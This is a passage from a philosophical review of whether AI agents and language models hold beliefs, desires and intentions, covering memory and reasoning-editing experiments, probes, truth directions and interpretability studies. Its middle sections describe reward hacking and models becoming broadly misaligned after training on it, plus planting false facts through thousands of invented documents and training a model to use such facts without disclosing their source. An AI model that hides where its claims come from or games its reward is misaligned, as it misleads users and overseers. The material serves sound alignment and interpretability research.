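| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes sense as rational given that belief or desire | Yes |
| Wide dispositionalism | The right tendencies, including tendencies to have conscious experiences | Borderline if they are not conscious |
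| Hedonic theory of desire | A tendency to feel pleasure when it seems that one has what one desires | No desires if they are not conscious |
| Representationalism | An inner representation with the right content and causal powers | Yes |
| Commonsense functionalism | A state that fills the role described by folk psychology | Yes |
| Psychofunctionalism | A state that fills the role described by a scientific theory of human cognition | Perhaps not |

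The first two verdicts follow easily, because these theories require little of an agent's internal workings. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that on some versions even a simple program trained by reward would have beliefs. Representationalism is more demanding. Fodor required that beliefs can be true or false and desires satisfied or unsatisfied, that both have causal powers, and that the generalisations of everyday psychology are largely true of them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that the sentences in the memory stream meet all three conditions, and remark that these agents' inner language is English.

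Psychofunctionalists can resist the claim that language agents have beliefs, because the internal workings of these agents differ so much from ours. They could reasonably ask whether an agent's memory shows anything like the fan effect, since shared labels such as "working memory" would not satisfy them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini grant that language agents may have no beliefs if psychofunctionalism is true, but mention Block's objection that the theory is chauvinistic.

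The claim about causal powers seems to be the weakest point in the argument. Park's agents were designed so that the contents of their memory affect what they do, and the party suggests that at least one stored goal did. But we can't assume that every sentence in every agent's memory affects its behavior. If a programmer writes "You desire that the cup is clean" in a file, whether the sentence affects the agent's behavior depends on what the model does with it.

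### Text, weights or both

If the robot believes that the cup is in the study, the obvious candidate for that belief is the sentence "The cup is in the study" in its memory. The sentence does nothing until a model reads it, but a map entry also does nothing until a route planner uses it, and an engineer can test the effect of either by rewriting it. Two robots with the same model weights can also disagree about where the cup is, so the weights can't explain the difference.

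Any other beliefs would have to be in the model's weights. If the robot looks in the kitchen when nothing in its memory mentions kitchens, whatever led it there came from the model's training. Finding a separate state for that belief among billions of weights is much harder than finding a sentence in a file.

Often the belief depends on both the memory and the model. Suppose the memory contains only "The owner left the cup beside her desk", and the model supplies the assumption that desks are usually in studies. The robot goes to the study and, if asked, answers that the cup is there. As with Newell's chess player, the belief consists of a stored item and the processes that draw conclusions from it. Changing either could change where the robot goes.

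The text and the weights can also conflict. Suppose the memory contains "The cup is in the bathroom", but the model's training biases it so strongly towards the kitchen that the robot goes there anyway, and says "the kitchen" when asked where the cup is. For a functionalist, the sentence in memory is then not the robot's belief about the cup. We have to find out case by case whether the text or the weights control the robot.

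It may not even be obvious which texts are part of the agent. Sumers and colleagues suggest that a store counts as the agent's memory if only the agent can change it, and as part of its surroundings if other people can. By this test, an online household inventory that the whole family edits is outside the robot. Its entry for the cup could still steer the robot just as a private file would, so a functionalist might want a better reason for excluding it. (Sumers and colleagues themselves allow designers to draw the boundary wherever it is useful.)

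### Removing or rewriting memories

Park and colleagues tested their Smallville agents by removing parts of the architecture. They interviewed the agents about their memories, plans and opinions, and had human judges rank the answers by believability. The complete agents did best. Those without reflection, the process that draws general conclusions from observations, did worse, and those with no observations, reflections or plans in memory did worse still. These parts therefore made the answers more believable. But an answer can be believable whether or not the memory behind it guides the agent's behavior, and removing a whole type of memory doesn't show whether the agent uses the meaning of any particular sentence in it.

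Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, came closer to testing that. They studied agents that try to improve by keeping records of past tasks, and they altered those records. Some records were raw step-by-step accounts of earlier successes, and others were condensed into general lessons. The researchers shuffled the steps of the raw records or swapped in records of unrelated tasks. They garbled the condensed lessons, or replaced them with irrelevant lessons or meaningless symbols.

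Changing the raw records usually made the agents much less successful, while changing the condensed lessons often made little difference. Most of the detailed results come from older models such as GPT-4o, but Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. In some question-answering tasks, the effects of the two changes were more similar.

An agent that ignores a garbled lesson may just be sensible, as a person would be in ignoring a note full of random symbols. A result from ReasoningBank, a system that stores only condensed lessons, is harder to explain this way. Agents doing tasks on websites did worse when researchers removed the lessons entirely, but replacing the lessons with irrelevant text or symbols did almost no harm and sometimes helped slightly. Tests with Gemini 3 Pro gave similar results. The agents apparently benefited from having some text in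 that place, but its meaning mostly didn't matter.

This counts against treating every sentence in an agent's memory as a belief. A condensed lesson may meet Fodor's first condition, because it is an English sentence with a definite meaning, yet that meaning may have no detectable effect on what the agent does. However, Zhao and colleagues mainly measured success rates, so the lessons could have changed an agent's behavior without changing how often it succeeded. They also found that many lessons were too vague to guide anyone, and that the models had sometimes already learned enough in training to do the task. A stored sentence about the cup's location would be more specific, and the model couldn't have learned it in training.

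### Rewriting the reasons before the robot acts

Many agents write out reasoning before they act. The household robot might write, "The owner wants the cup. It is in the kitchen, so I will go there." If this text helps steer the robot, changing it should change what the robot does. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated robot arm in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*. The arm's controller, DeepThinkVLA, is a single model that takes a camera image and an instruction, writes a short piece of reasoning, and then produces the next ten movements.

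The researchers used ten tasks set in the same scene, so the robot could identify the right one only from language. They changed the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both. For example, "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". In the most important condition, the robot received a wrong instruction together with the reasoning the same model had written for the correct instruction. Each condition had 600 runs.

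| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Baseline |
| Right | Wrong object | 20.8 points below baseline |
| Wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | 85.8 points below baseline |
| Wrong object | Right | 38.0 points below baseline |

Supplying the right reasoning restored 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate, and all ten tasks improved. The reasoning therefore helped cause the robot's movements and didn't just describe them. This is stronger evidence than the drop in success under wrong reasoning, because a strange sentence might only confuse the model. Here, the text guided the robot back to a task that appeared nowhere else in its input.

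The instruction evidently also affected the movements independently of the written reasoning. When the reasoning was right but the instruction was wrong, success was still 38 points below baseline, although Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of only 5 to 15 points. Models differ in whether the reasoning or the instruction has more effect. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment that gave another robot controller, GraspVLA, reasoning that did not match its instructions. GraspVLA did what the reasoning described in 94% of trials and never followed the instruction.

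The experiment also doesn't separate belief from desire, because changing "stove" everywhere in DeepThinkVLA's reasoning changes both the belief about where the stove is and the immediate goal of turning its knob. To separate them on the household robot, an engineer would have to change "the cup is in the kitchen" while leaving "the owner wants the cup" as it was, and then do the reverse.

Reasoning that steers a robot can still be a poor account of why the robot acted, because the text may leave out other causes, such as the direct effect of the instruction. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues write in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) that it is poorly understood whether a robot's written reasoning truthfully reflects how its controller decides. They trained a second model to score such reasoning on whether it fitted what the camera showed and whether each step followed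 from the last, and used the scores as a reward in further training. The robot's controller then responded 1.6 times as well as a leading alternative to rare situations in an artificial test set. This suggests that better reasoning helps, but reasoning can be accurate and coherent without having caused the robot's action.

A robot's written plan can also cause a movement that goes wrong. If the robot writes "pick up the cup" and knocks the cup over, the plan may still have caused it to reach out. *Do What You Say* (2025) concerns this gap between the written plan and the physical result.

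Researchers have designed similar tests for agents that answer questions or make decisions in text. In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), a model first fills in something like a checklist. The experimenters then edit the checklist so that a different decision becomes correct, without changing the original input, and check whether the model's decision changes. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and reruns the agent from there. Because the later steps can also change, an unchanged outcome is hard to interpret. If someone inserts "the cup is in the study" just after the camera has shown the cup in the kitchen, the robot might write "No, I can see it here" and make the same trip as before, even though the inserted sentence affected its reasoning.

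An engineer could test which of two reasons the robot acted on by using a case where both reasons lead to the same first step but different later ones. Suppose the robot is asked to fetch a cup from the kitchen, where its charging dock also is, and it writes that it is going there for the cup. Before it sets off, the engineer changes this to "I am going there to charge." If the robot drives to the kitchen and docks, the written reason controlled at least what it did on arrival. If it picks up the cup anyway, the original request is probably still controlling its behavior.

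## Whether a neural network can hold separate beliefs

An engineer can edit one sentence in a language agent's memory without changing the others, but a single belief is harder to find in its model's weights. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that in some neural networks nothing corresponds to a single belief. They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, people have no beliefs.

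### Beliefs that come and go one at a time

According to Ramsey and colleagues, folk psychology assumes that beliefs have content, that they cause actions and other beliefs, and that they are "functionally discrete". This means that someone can gain or lose one belief while the rest stay the same, and that one belief can be at work while another does nothing. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten that his car keys are in the refrigerator, and having forgotten nothing else. (He could not have had that belief without knowing something about cars and refrigerators.)

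Alice wants both to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, so she goes to her office. As in Davidson's cases, we assume that there is a fact about which desire caused her to go. We also assume that there is a fact about which beliefs a person used in an inference. For example, Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is not running. The butler claims to have stayed at the hotel and come back on the train. When Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, he may have used either belief or both.

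Older models of memory fit these assumptions easily. In a semantic network, which is a diagram of linked concepts and not a neural network, each proposition has its own node. A modeller can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing anything else, and can check whether a given search of memory reached that node.

### Sixteen propositions in one network

Ramsey and colleagues built a neural network, Network A, that classifies simple sentences about animals as true or false. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight of the input units encode the animal, and the other eight encode the feature it is said to have.

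| Sentence | Code for the animal | Code for what it has | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | True |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | True |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | False |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | True |

Training adjusted the strengths of the connections and each unit's bias, a number added to its total. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 73 of these adjustable numbers. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for all ten true sentences and below 0.1 for all six false ones. The trained network also classified two new sentences correctly, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

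None of the 73 numbers stores "Dogs have fur". The network uses many of them for each answer and uses each one for many sentences. The researchers then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen sentences and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". It differed from Network A in many places, and they could not identify any of the differences as the one that stored the new proposition.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sets out their argument in four steps:

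1. No separate part of the network represents a particular proposition.
2. So no representation of a particular proposition causes anything the network does.
3. Folk psychology implies that particular beliefs have effects on particular occasions.
4. So if the best models of human thinking are networks of this kind, folk psychology is false.

Ramsey and colleagues think that if human memory were a network of this kind, beliefs would turn out not to exist, just as there turned out to be no caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought heat consisted of. A theory can also be wrong about things that do exist, as astronomy before Copernicus was about the planets, but they think nothing in the network is enough like a belief to be one. They admit that this is a judgement call. They don't claim that human memory is such a network, and their argument applies only if the networks compete with psychological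 theories instead of describing how a brain carries them out.

Much depends on that last condition. Countless different networks could store "dogs have fur" with nothing in common that we could describe in terms of units and weights. Fodor suggested this point, which resembles his long disjunction of physical states. He thought such disjunctions showed that psychology needs kinds of its own. Ramsey and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion because they treat the units and weights as the psychology, which leaves no higher level at which the networks could be alike. But we have to find out whether a network has a useful higher-level description, and calling it a psychological model doesn't settle that.

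The comparison between the two networks also shows less than it seems to, because networks trained on exactly the same sentences can end up with quite different weights if they start from different random ones. A better way to see what "Fish have eggs" changes would be to continue training Network A with that sentence added and compare its weights before and after.

### Beliefs as patterns of activity

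A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knew the system well could erase that sentence alone. Perhaps Network A likewise has a hidden code that would allow each belief to be erased separately. Ramsey and colleagues accept that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but they think critics have to show that one is likely to exist.

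Others suggested looking for beliefs in the network's activity instead of its weights. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each sentence produces its own pattern. The reply is that beliefs can last for years, whereas the pattern exists only while the network processes the sentence. The network also has only one pattern at a time.

This is convincing about beliefs that are not in use, but less so about those that are. One pattern of activity can carry several pieces of information, just as Block and Fodor allowed that a belief could be a feature shared by many of a machine's total states. Geiger and colleagues describe a trained network in which the separate variables appeared once researchers measured activity along new axes. So when a robot sets off, the activity in its network might carry both the cup's location and the state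 of the hall door, and an engineer might be able to change one piece of information without changing the other.

An unused belief might be a disposition to produce a certain activation pattern, just as a dry sugar cube is still soluble. Ramsey and colleagues reply that Network A's dispositions cannot act separately because they all depend on the same weights. Clouseau's belief about the hotel, by contrast, can affect his reasoning while his belief about the train does not.

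This is their best reply, though Network A is a poor test of it. The network evaluates one sentence at a time and never reasons from one to another, so it has no opportunity to use one belief and not another. The closest it comes is accepting "Cats have legs". One could retrain the network without "Dogs have legs" and see whether it still accepts the sentence about cats. This test would give some meaning to the question of what the network relied on, but the answer would identify a training sentence rather than a separate inner state.

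### What Egan's reply costs

Egan agrees that folk psychology treats beliefs as inner causes and, more or less, that it treats them as discrete. She objects to the move from step 1 to step 2, because a representation can be spread over a network and still have effects. She compares such a representation to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which causes the disease even though the complicated structure that makes up the gene may not be a unit of interest to biochemists. She also cites a simple network, described by Forster and Saidel, in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread out.

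On a "minimalist" reading, folk psychology describes what beliefs do and makes no claim about what realises them. By the age of six or seven, children are good at explaining people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires, but there is no evidence that they have any view about whether these inner causes are separate structures. In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan poses a dilemma for those who think discoveries about neural networks threaten folk psychology. If folk psychology needs only some mechanism to make beliefs work, these discoveries don't threaten it. If it needs a particular kind of mechanism, they might, but nothing in everyday practice shows that it does.

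This seems right about what ordinary people assume, but it is less comforting for anyone who wants beliefs to be causes. Egan thinks only fantastic discoveries, such as Martian scientists operating most people's bodies by remote control, would clearly show folk psychology to be false. Nobody operates Block's lookup table by remote control, so it passes that test. Whether it also has inner states with the right causes and effects depends, as with Putnam's rock, on how freely we may group its states. A reading that doesn't specify what realises beliefs sets no limit on that grouping.

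Geneticists can study a gene's effects without knowing its chemistry, by tracking who inherits it and who falls ill. Someone who claims that a belief spread across a network is a cause needs similar evidence, and the obvious way to get it is to intervene on one belief.

### Changing one fact in a language model

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where a language model stored a particular fact in its weights, and edited the weights there to replace the fact. The following year, Peter Hase and colleagues found that where a fact seemed to be stored did not predict where editing worked. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited weights had held the fact.

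Nor does it show that the model believes the new fact. A model might answer that the capital of France is Rome and still send a visitor to Paris to see the French parliament. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how far such changes go. They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, and compared three methods:

- **Prompting.** Another model wrote 20 system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), and the researchers used the most convincing.
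- **Direct editing.** A method called AlphaEdit changes the weights so that the model's representation of a subject leads to a new object, for example from "France" to "Rome".
- **Training on documents.** The model trained on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and similar documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the models to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. On tasks like these, prompted and document-trained models generally used the false fact unless it was blatantly false. Directly edited models did badly. They often picked up one consequence of the fact without forming a coherent belief.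 (AlphaEdit is designed for short facts that link two things, and the researchers had to break complicated stories into such pieces, so the comparison may be a little unfair to it.)

The researchers also challenged the implanted facts, for instance by having a second model argue against them for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the facts, while document-trained models mostly kept them. Longer reasoning made little difference. Another model, Qwen3-32B, changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

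Blatantly false facts were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model may still have held the belief, since people also fail to use what they believe. Ramsey and colleagues themselves mention someone who keeps searching the bedroom for keys that he has long believed are in the refrigerator.

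How well the model learned a new fact depended on what it had learned before. On most tests, the probability it gave to the false answer before training accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between facts. A belief is thus harder to change on its own when the new belief conflicts with much of the model's other knowledge, as one would expect in people.

The change to the weights could also be simple. Slocum and colleagues restricted training to "rank-one" changes, in which two lists of numbers determine the change to a whole table of weights. Training still instilled the facts, with ten passes through the documents instead of one. A change can therefore affect very many weights and still have a simple description, which we would not have expected from Networks A and B.

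### Side effects on other beliefs

A good edit to one fact should also change the facts that depend on it. If a player moves to a new team, facts that depend on the team should change, but the player's nationality should not. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) calls it a positive ripple effect when dependent facts change consistently, and a negative one when an edit accidentally disturbs independent facts. Negative effects are a particular risk when a model represents the facts close together. If the robot's model learns that its household keeps cups in the study, the robot should take clean cups there but still look for towels in the bathroom.

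Training on documents can also affect unrelated answers. After learning a false story about the approval of a drug called Relyvrio, a model might mention the drug when someone asks about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing in web documents and marking the invented ones with a special prefix reduced this but did not eliminate it. A model can bring up a subject too often without its beliefs about other subjects changing, as people with a new enthusiasm do.

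More worryingly, a later experiment found that implanting one false belief also changed unrelated ones. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked models whether 24 real things and 24 fictional ones were real, including "orrenite", which the researchers had made up for the test. Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones, although their scores on three general tests barely changed.

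Mainly to avoid training a new model for each fact, Sutradhar and Roger trained one model, based on Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in a labelled slot before each document. They then put new facts in the slot and measured how often the model used them without mentioning where they came from. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and 0.86 after training on 10,000. This model kept most of its ability to recognise invented things.

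In this model, one can add or remove a belief by changing one line of text, which is very close to what folk psychology assumes. But the separate item is in the prompt, and the weights contain only a general tendency to accept whatever is in the slot. When challenged, the model also gave up these facts more readily than models trained on a single fact did. Further training rewarded it for using the facts without mentioning the slot. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this may have taught it to stop mentioning the slot without making it believe the facts more strongly.

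Implanted beliefs may also fail to influence what a model learns later. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. The models described reward hacking favourably, but still became misaligned in many other ways when they were then trained to do it. Telling models during that training that reward hacking was acceptable prevented this wider misalignment. The models trained on documents had therefore acquired only part of the belief's functional role. New associations steered later learning predictably, but attempts to override existing ones had unpredictable effects.

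Together, the experiments count against the claim that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored proposition has effects in a network. Changing a model's belief about baking temperatures changed its estimates of bakery budgets, although nobody had identified a separate part of the model that held the belief. But the researchers taught the model a whole story with supporting details rather than a single proposition, and the most narrowly targeted edits worked worst. Training can also add a proposition without creating a separate state for it, as Ramsey and colleagues could say of Network B, which learned that fish have eggs.

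Editing also cannot show which desire caused Alice to go to her office. If we removed her desire to send e-mail, she would still go to see her assistant, whichever desire had caused the original trip. Similarly, changing what a model has learned shows only whether its answer depends on a fact, given everything else it has learned. To find out which of two beliefs produced a particular answer when either would have been enough, an experimenter has to change the model's activity while it is producing that answer.

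## Testing language models for beliefs, desires and intentions

An experimenter who wants to change one of a language model's beliefs while it answers a question first has to find that belief in the model's activity. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a research programme for finding such beliefs. Interpretability research tries to explain what AI systems are doing in terms that people can understand, and Chalmers wants some of those explanations to mention beliefs, goals and other propositional attitudes. He aims for "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes.

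### What a thought log would contain

Chalmers gives a sample log for a chess program. A similar log for the household robot might contain these entries:

- Goal: I fetch the cup.
- Judgement, with probability 0.8: if I go to the kitchen, I will find the cup.
- Goal: I go to the kitchen.
- Action: I go to the kitchen.

Much interpretability research identifies concepts, but a log must record whole propositions. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying the right proposition still doesn't show whether the system believes it, wants it to be true, or is merely supposing it while comparing plans.

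No log of attitudes could be complete, because anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes infinitely many others of the form "that or something else". Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes active at the time, which in a neural network would be in the activity rather than the weights. He also describes "reason logging", which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. Researchers could use such a log to answer Davidson's question, as long as the links recorded actual causes.

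The project has a precedent in philosophy. In 1973 Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour. Lewis replied a year later with a version in which the interpreter knows every physical fact about the person. Nobody knows that much about a human brain, but researchers can know almost everything about the computations in an AI system. They still need a theory of which computational facts make it true that a system believes something. According to Chalmers, most theories appeal to information, to use, or to both. A state represents cups on an information theory if it occurs when cups are around, and on a use theory if it leads to behaviour directed at cups.

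### How a probe works

Researchers usually look for information in a network with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity. Suppose we want to know whether the robot's language model records which room the cup is in. We run the model on many descriptions of the house, some with the cup in the kitchen and some with it in the study, and save the activity of one layer each time. We then train the probe to identify the cup's room from this activity alone, and test it on activity from new descriptions.

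The simplest probes are linear. They multiply each unit's activity by a weight and add up the results. If two units have activities of 3 and 1 when the cup is in the kitchen, and 1 and 3 when it is in the study, a probe with weights of 1 and −1 gives 2 for the kitchen and −2 for the study.

This probe would be right every time, even if the robot's planner never read either unit. The planner might get the location from a third unit that carries the same information. If we then swapped the activities of the first two units, the probe would report "study", but the robot would still drive to the kitchen. Chalmers notes the common objection that correlations are easy to find, and adds that researchers can strengthen the evidence by changing the activity and observing what the system does.

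### Four conditions for a belief

In 2024, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions that an internal state of a language model should meet to count as a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarise them roughly as follows:

| Condition | What it requires | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is usually true where we would expect the system to know the truth | It usually says "kitchen" when the cup is there |
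| Coherence | It fits logically with the system's other such states | The robot does not also represent the kitchen as empty |
| Uniformity | States of the same kind occur across many subjects | It stores the positions of towels and doors in the same way |
| Use | The state helps to produce what the system does | Changing it changes where the robot goes |

A probe alone can test the first three. The fourth requires an intervention, or some other evidence about causes.

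### Board states in Othello

In the board game Othello, players place black and white discs on 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or describing the board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves, although there are far too many possible positions to memorise. The researchers trained probes to determine from the model's activity whether each square was black, white or blank. Goldstein and Levinstein give the probes' error rate as 1.7% in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*.

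The researchers also altered the model's activity, for example so that a probe would read a white disc on square e4 instead of a black one. The list of moves stayed the same, but the model chose moves that suited the altered board. Its record of the board is therefore accurate, and the model uses it. The record is also somewhat coherent, since the altered square combined sensibly with the others. But the experiment doesn't test uniformity, because the model handles only one game.

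Othello-GPT also has no desire that we could change. It learned to continue lists of moves, not to win, so we can't test whether the same board state would lead to a different move under a different goal. One of the main reasons for calling the household robot's map entry a belief was that its effect on the robot's actions depended on the robot's goals.

The results of probing also depend on which concepts researchers look for. Li and colleagues needed non-linear probes, but Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked when they labelled discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The model produces moves for both sides in turn, so whether a disc belongs to the player about to move matters more than its colour. A researcher who had tried only linear probes for colour might have concluded that the model did not represent the board well.

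### From truth probes to truth directions

Other researchers have looked for a general marker of truth in models trained on ordinary text. If the statements a model treats as true differ from those it treats as false along a single direction in its activity, one probe could test for any belief.

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to classify statements as true or false from the activity they produced in two language models. The probes' average accuracy was 71% for one model and 83% for the other. However, they were trained on affirmative statements. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested this kind of probe on negated statements, such as "Paris is not in Spain", it failed to generalise, so it had not detected truth in general.

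Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark studied models from the Llama 2 family and reported that sufficiently large models represent truth along a linear direction. A direction learned from one set of statements also distinguished true from false statements in other sets. Altering a model's internal activity could change whether it treated a statement as true, which is some evidence that the model uses this representation.

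In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation for the trouble with negation. They found two relevant directions in several models. One is a general truth direction. The other also separates true from false, but points the opposite way for negated statements. Some made-up numbers illustrate what this does to a probe:

| Statement | General direction | Direction that reverses with negation | Sum |
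|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +2 | +1 |

Training a probe on only the first two statements doesn't teach it to ignore either direction. If it adds the two directions, it classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. A probe that uses only the general direction classifies all four correctly. Bürger and colleagues used both directions to tell simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, and found that the general direction also worked for unfamiliar topics.

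| Candidate for a belief | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board state in Othello-GPT | High | Partial | One game only | Shown by intervention |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | Affirmative statements only | Fails on negation | Limited | Not shown |
| Marks and Tegmark's direction | Good in large models | Partial | Good | Some evidence from intervention |
| Bürger and colleagues' two directions | Good, including negation | Better, because it handles negation | Good | Not shown by the separation itself |

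None of the candidates clearly meets all four conditions. Friedman and Duede add that a probe for truth may be detecting something that usually goes with truth, such as being widely believed by experts. Researchers could test this with true statements that most people reject and false ones that most people accept. Friedman and Duede also think that a mind with a direction for truth that it rarely used would be unlike anything in human psychology.

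### Consistent preferences

There is less research on desires. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and tested whether the choices fitted a single scale of utility. They treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

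where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If fetching the cup has a mean utility of 1, tidying a toy has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of ½, the robot's model should choose the cup with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time. If it instead preferred the cup to the toy, the toy to a book and the book to the cup, no scale would fit its choices well. Mazeika and colleagues found that the choices of larger, more capable models fitted better.

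Critics object that a forced choice produces an answer even if the model has no preference. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in the same year that models' answers to questions about values were highly unstable when the question format changed. This instability doesn't explain away the consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found, since random answers would not fit a scale so well. But it makes it harder to tell whether the scale describes the model in general or only its answers to one format of question.

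Even stable answers would show only what a model chooses when asked. A desire should also affect what an agent does when nobody mentions the options. Friedman and Duede discuss a longer list of signs of desire, which Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take from the philosopher Schroeder. Someone who desires a thing tends to act to bring it about, to feel pleasure when it seems to be happening, and to notice information that bears on it. Researchers could test for the last sign. If the robot wants a clean cup, it should pick out a remark about the dishwasher from a long conversation about something else.

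Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations that affect their outputs, but leave open whether those outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation. Models' behaviour in games suggests that the outputs might be stable enough, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't consider the evidence decisive.

### Function vectors and planned rhymes

Friedman and Duede discuss Williams's analysis of intentions, which starts from Bratman's account. Williams looks for states that have the function of making the world fit their content, can concern distant outcomes, can have abstract content, resist reconsideration, and take part in planning.

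One candidate is the function vector. A model shown "hot, cold; big, small; up," will probably continue with "down". To build the function vector, researchers identify the attention heads (parts of the network that move information between words) that contribute most to getting such answers right, average each head's output over many examples of the task, and add up the averages. Inserting the resulting list of numbers while the model processes other text can make it give opposites there too.

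The other candidate is "output features", which directly raise or lower the probability of particular words. Researchers find these by replacing parts of a model with simpler parts trained to give the same outputs, then tracing which features affect which.

In the best-known experiment on output features, Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and the model ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

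Williams concludes that function vectors and output features can have abstract content, can concern words at least ten places ahead, and plausibly have the function of bringing about what they represent. They meet the criterion of commitment less well, because a rival rhyme still influences the line after a model has apparently settled on another. Williams thinks that if these states are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from ours.

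Friedman and Duede reply that people often plan with a backup in mind too. Someone may choose a route to the station partly because it passes a taxi rank, in case the bus doesn't come. The switch from "rabbit" to "habit" fits this reading, but it would also happen if both words were simply candidates and the researchers had removed the stronger one. We could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the model chooses earlier words that keep the second rhyme possible, and whether it stops doing so when the first rhyme is certain to work.

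### Reading words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a different way of reading a model's activity in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so.

A language model passes long lists of numbers through a series of layers and turns the last list into a score for every token (a word or part of a word). For each layer ℓ, the researchers measured how small changes in that layer's list, h_ℓ, affect the final list, both at the same point in the text and at later points. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts:

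J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying J_ℓ by the table that turns the final list into scores gives a direction for each token. Moving the activity along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to say "spider" now or later. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, and they use "J-space" for the part of the activity that can be built from a few of these directions, usually 25 or fewer. Unlike a probe, the lens is built from causal effects, although only from average effects on what the model says.

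One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of activity along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and left everything else unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that needed a similar unstated step, the swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

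This result would be less interesting if the direction for "spider" already contained part of the direction for "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and used it to work out the number.

They also tested whether any representation of the concept would work as well as the one in the J-space. They derived a second representation of each unstated concept without the lens, by averaging the activity from prompts that implied it, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variation, but exchanging it alone changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. When the researchers also held the J-space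 fixed, so that the outside part could not act through it, the outside part's success rate fell from 28% to 6%.

### When a readable belief does nothing

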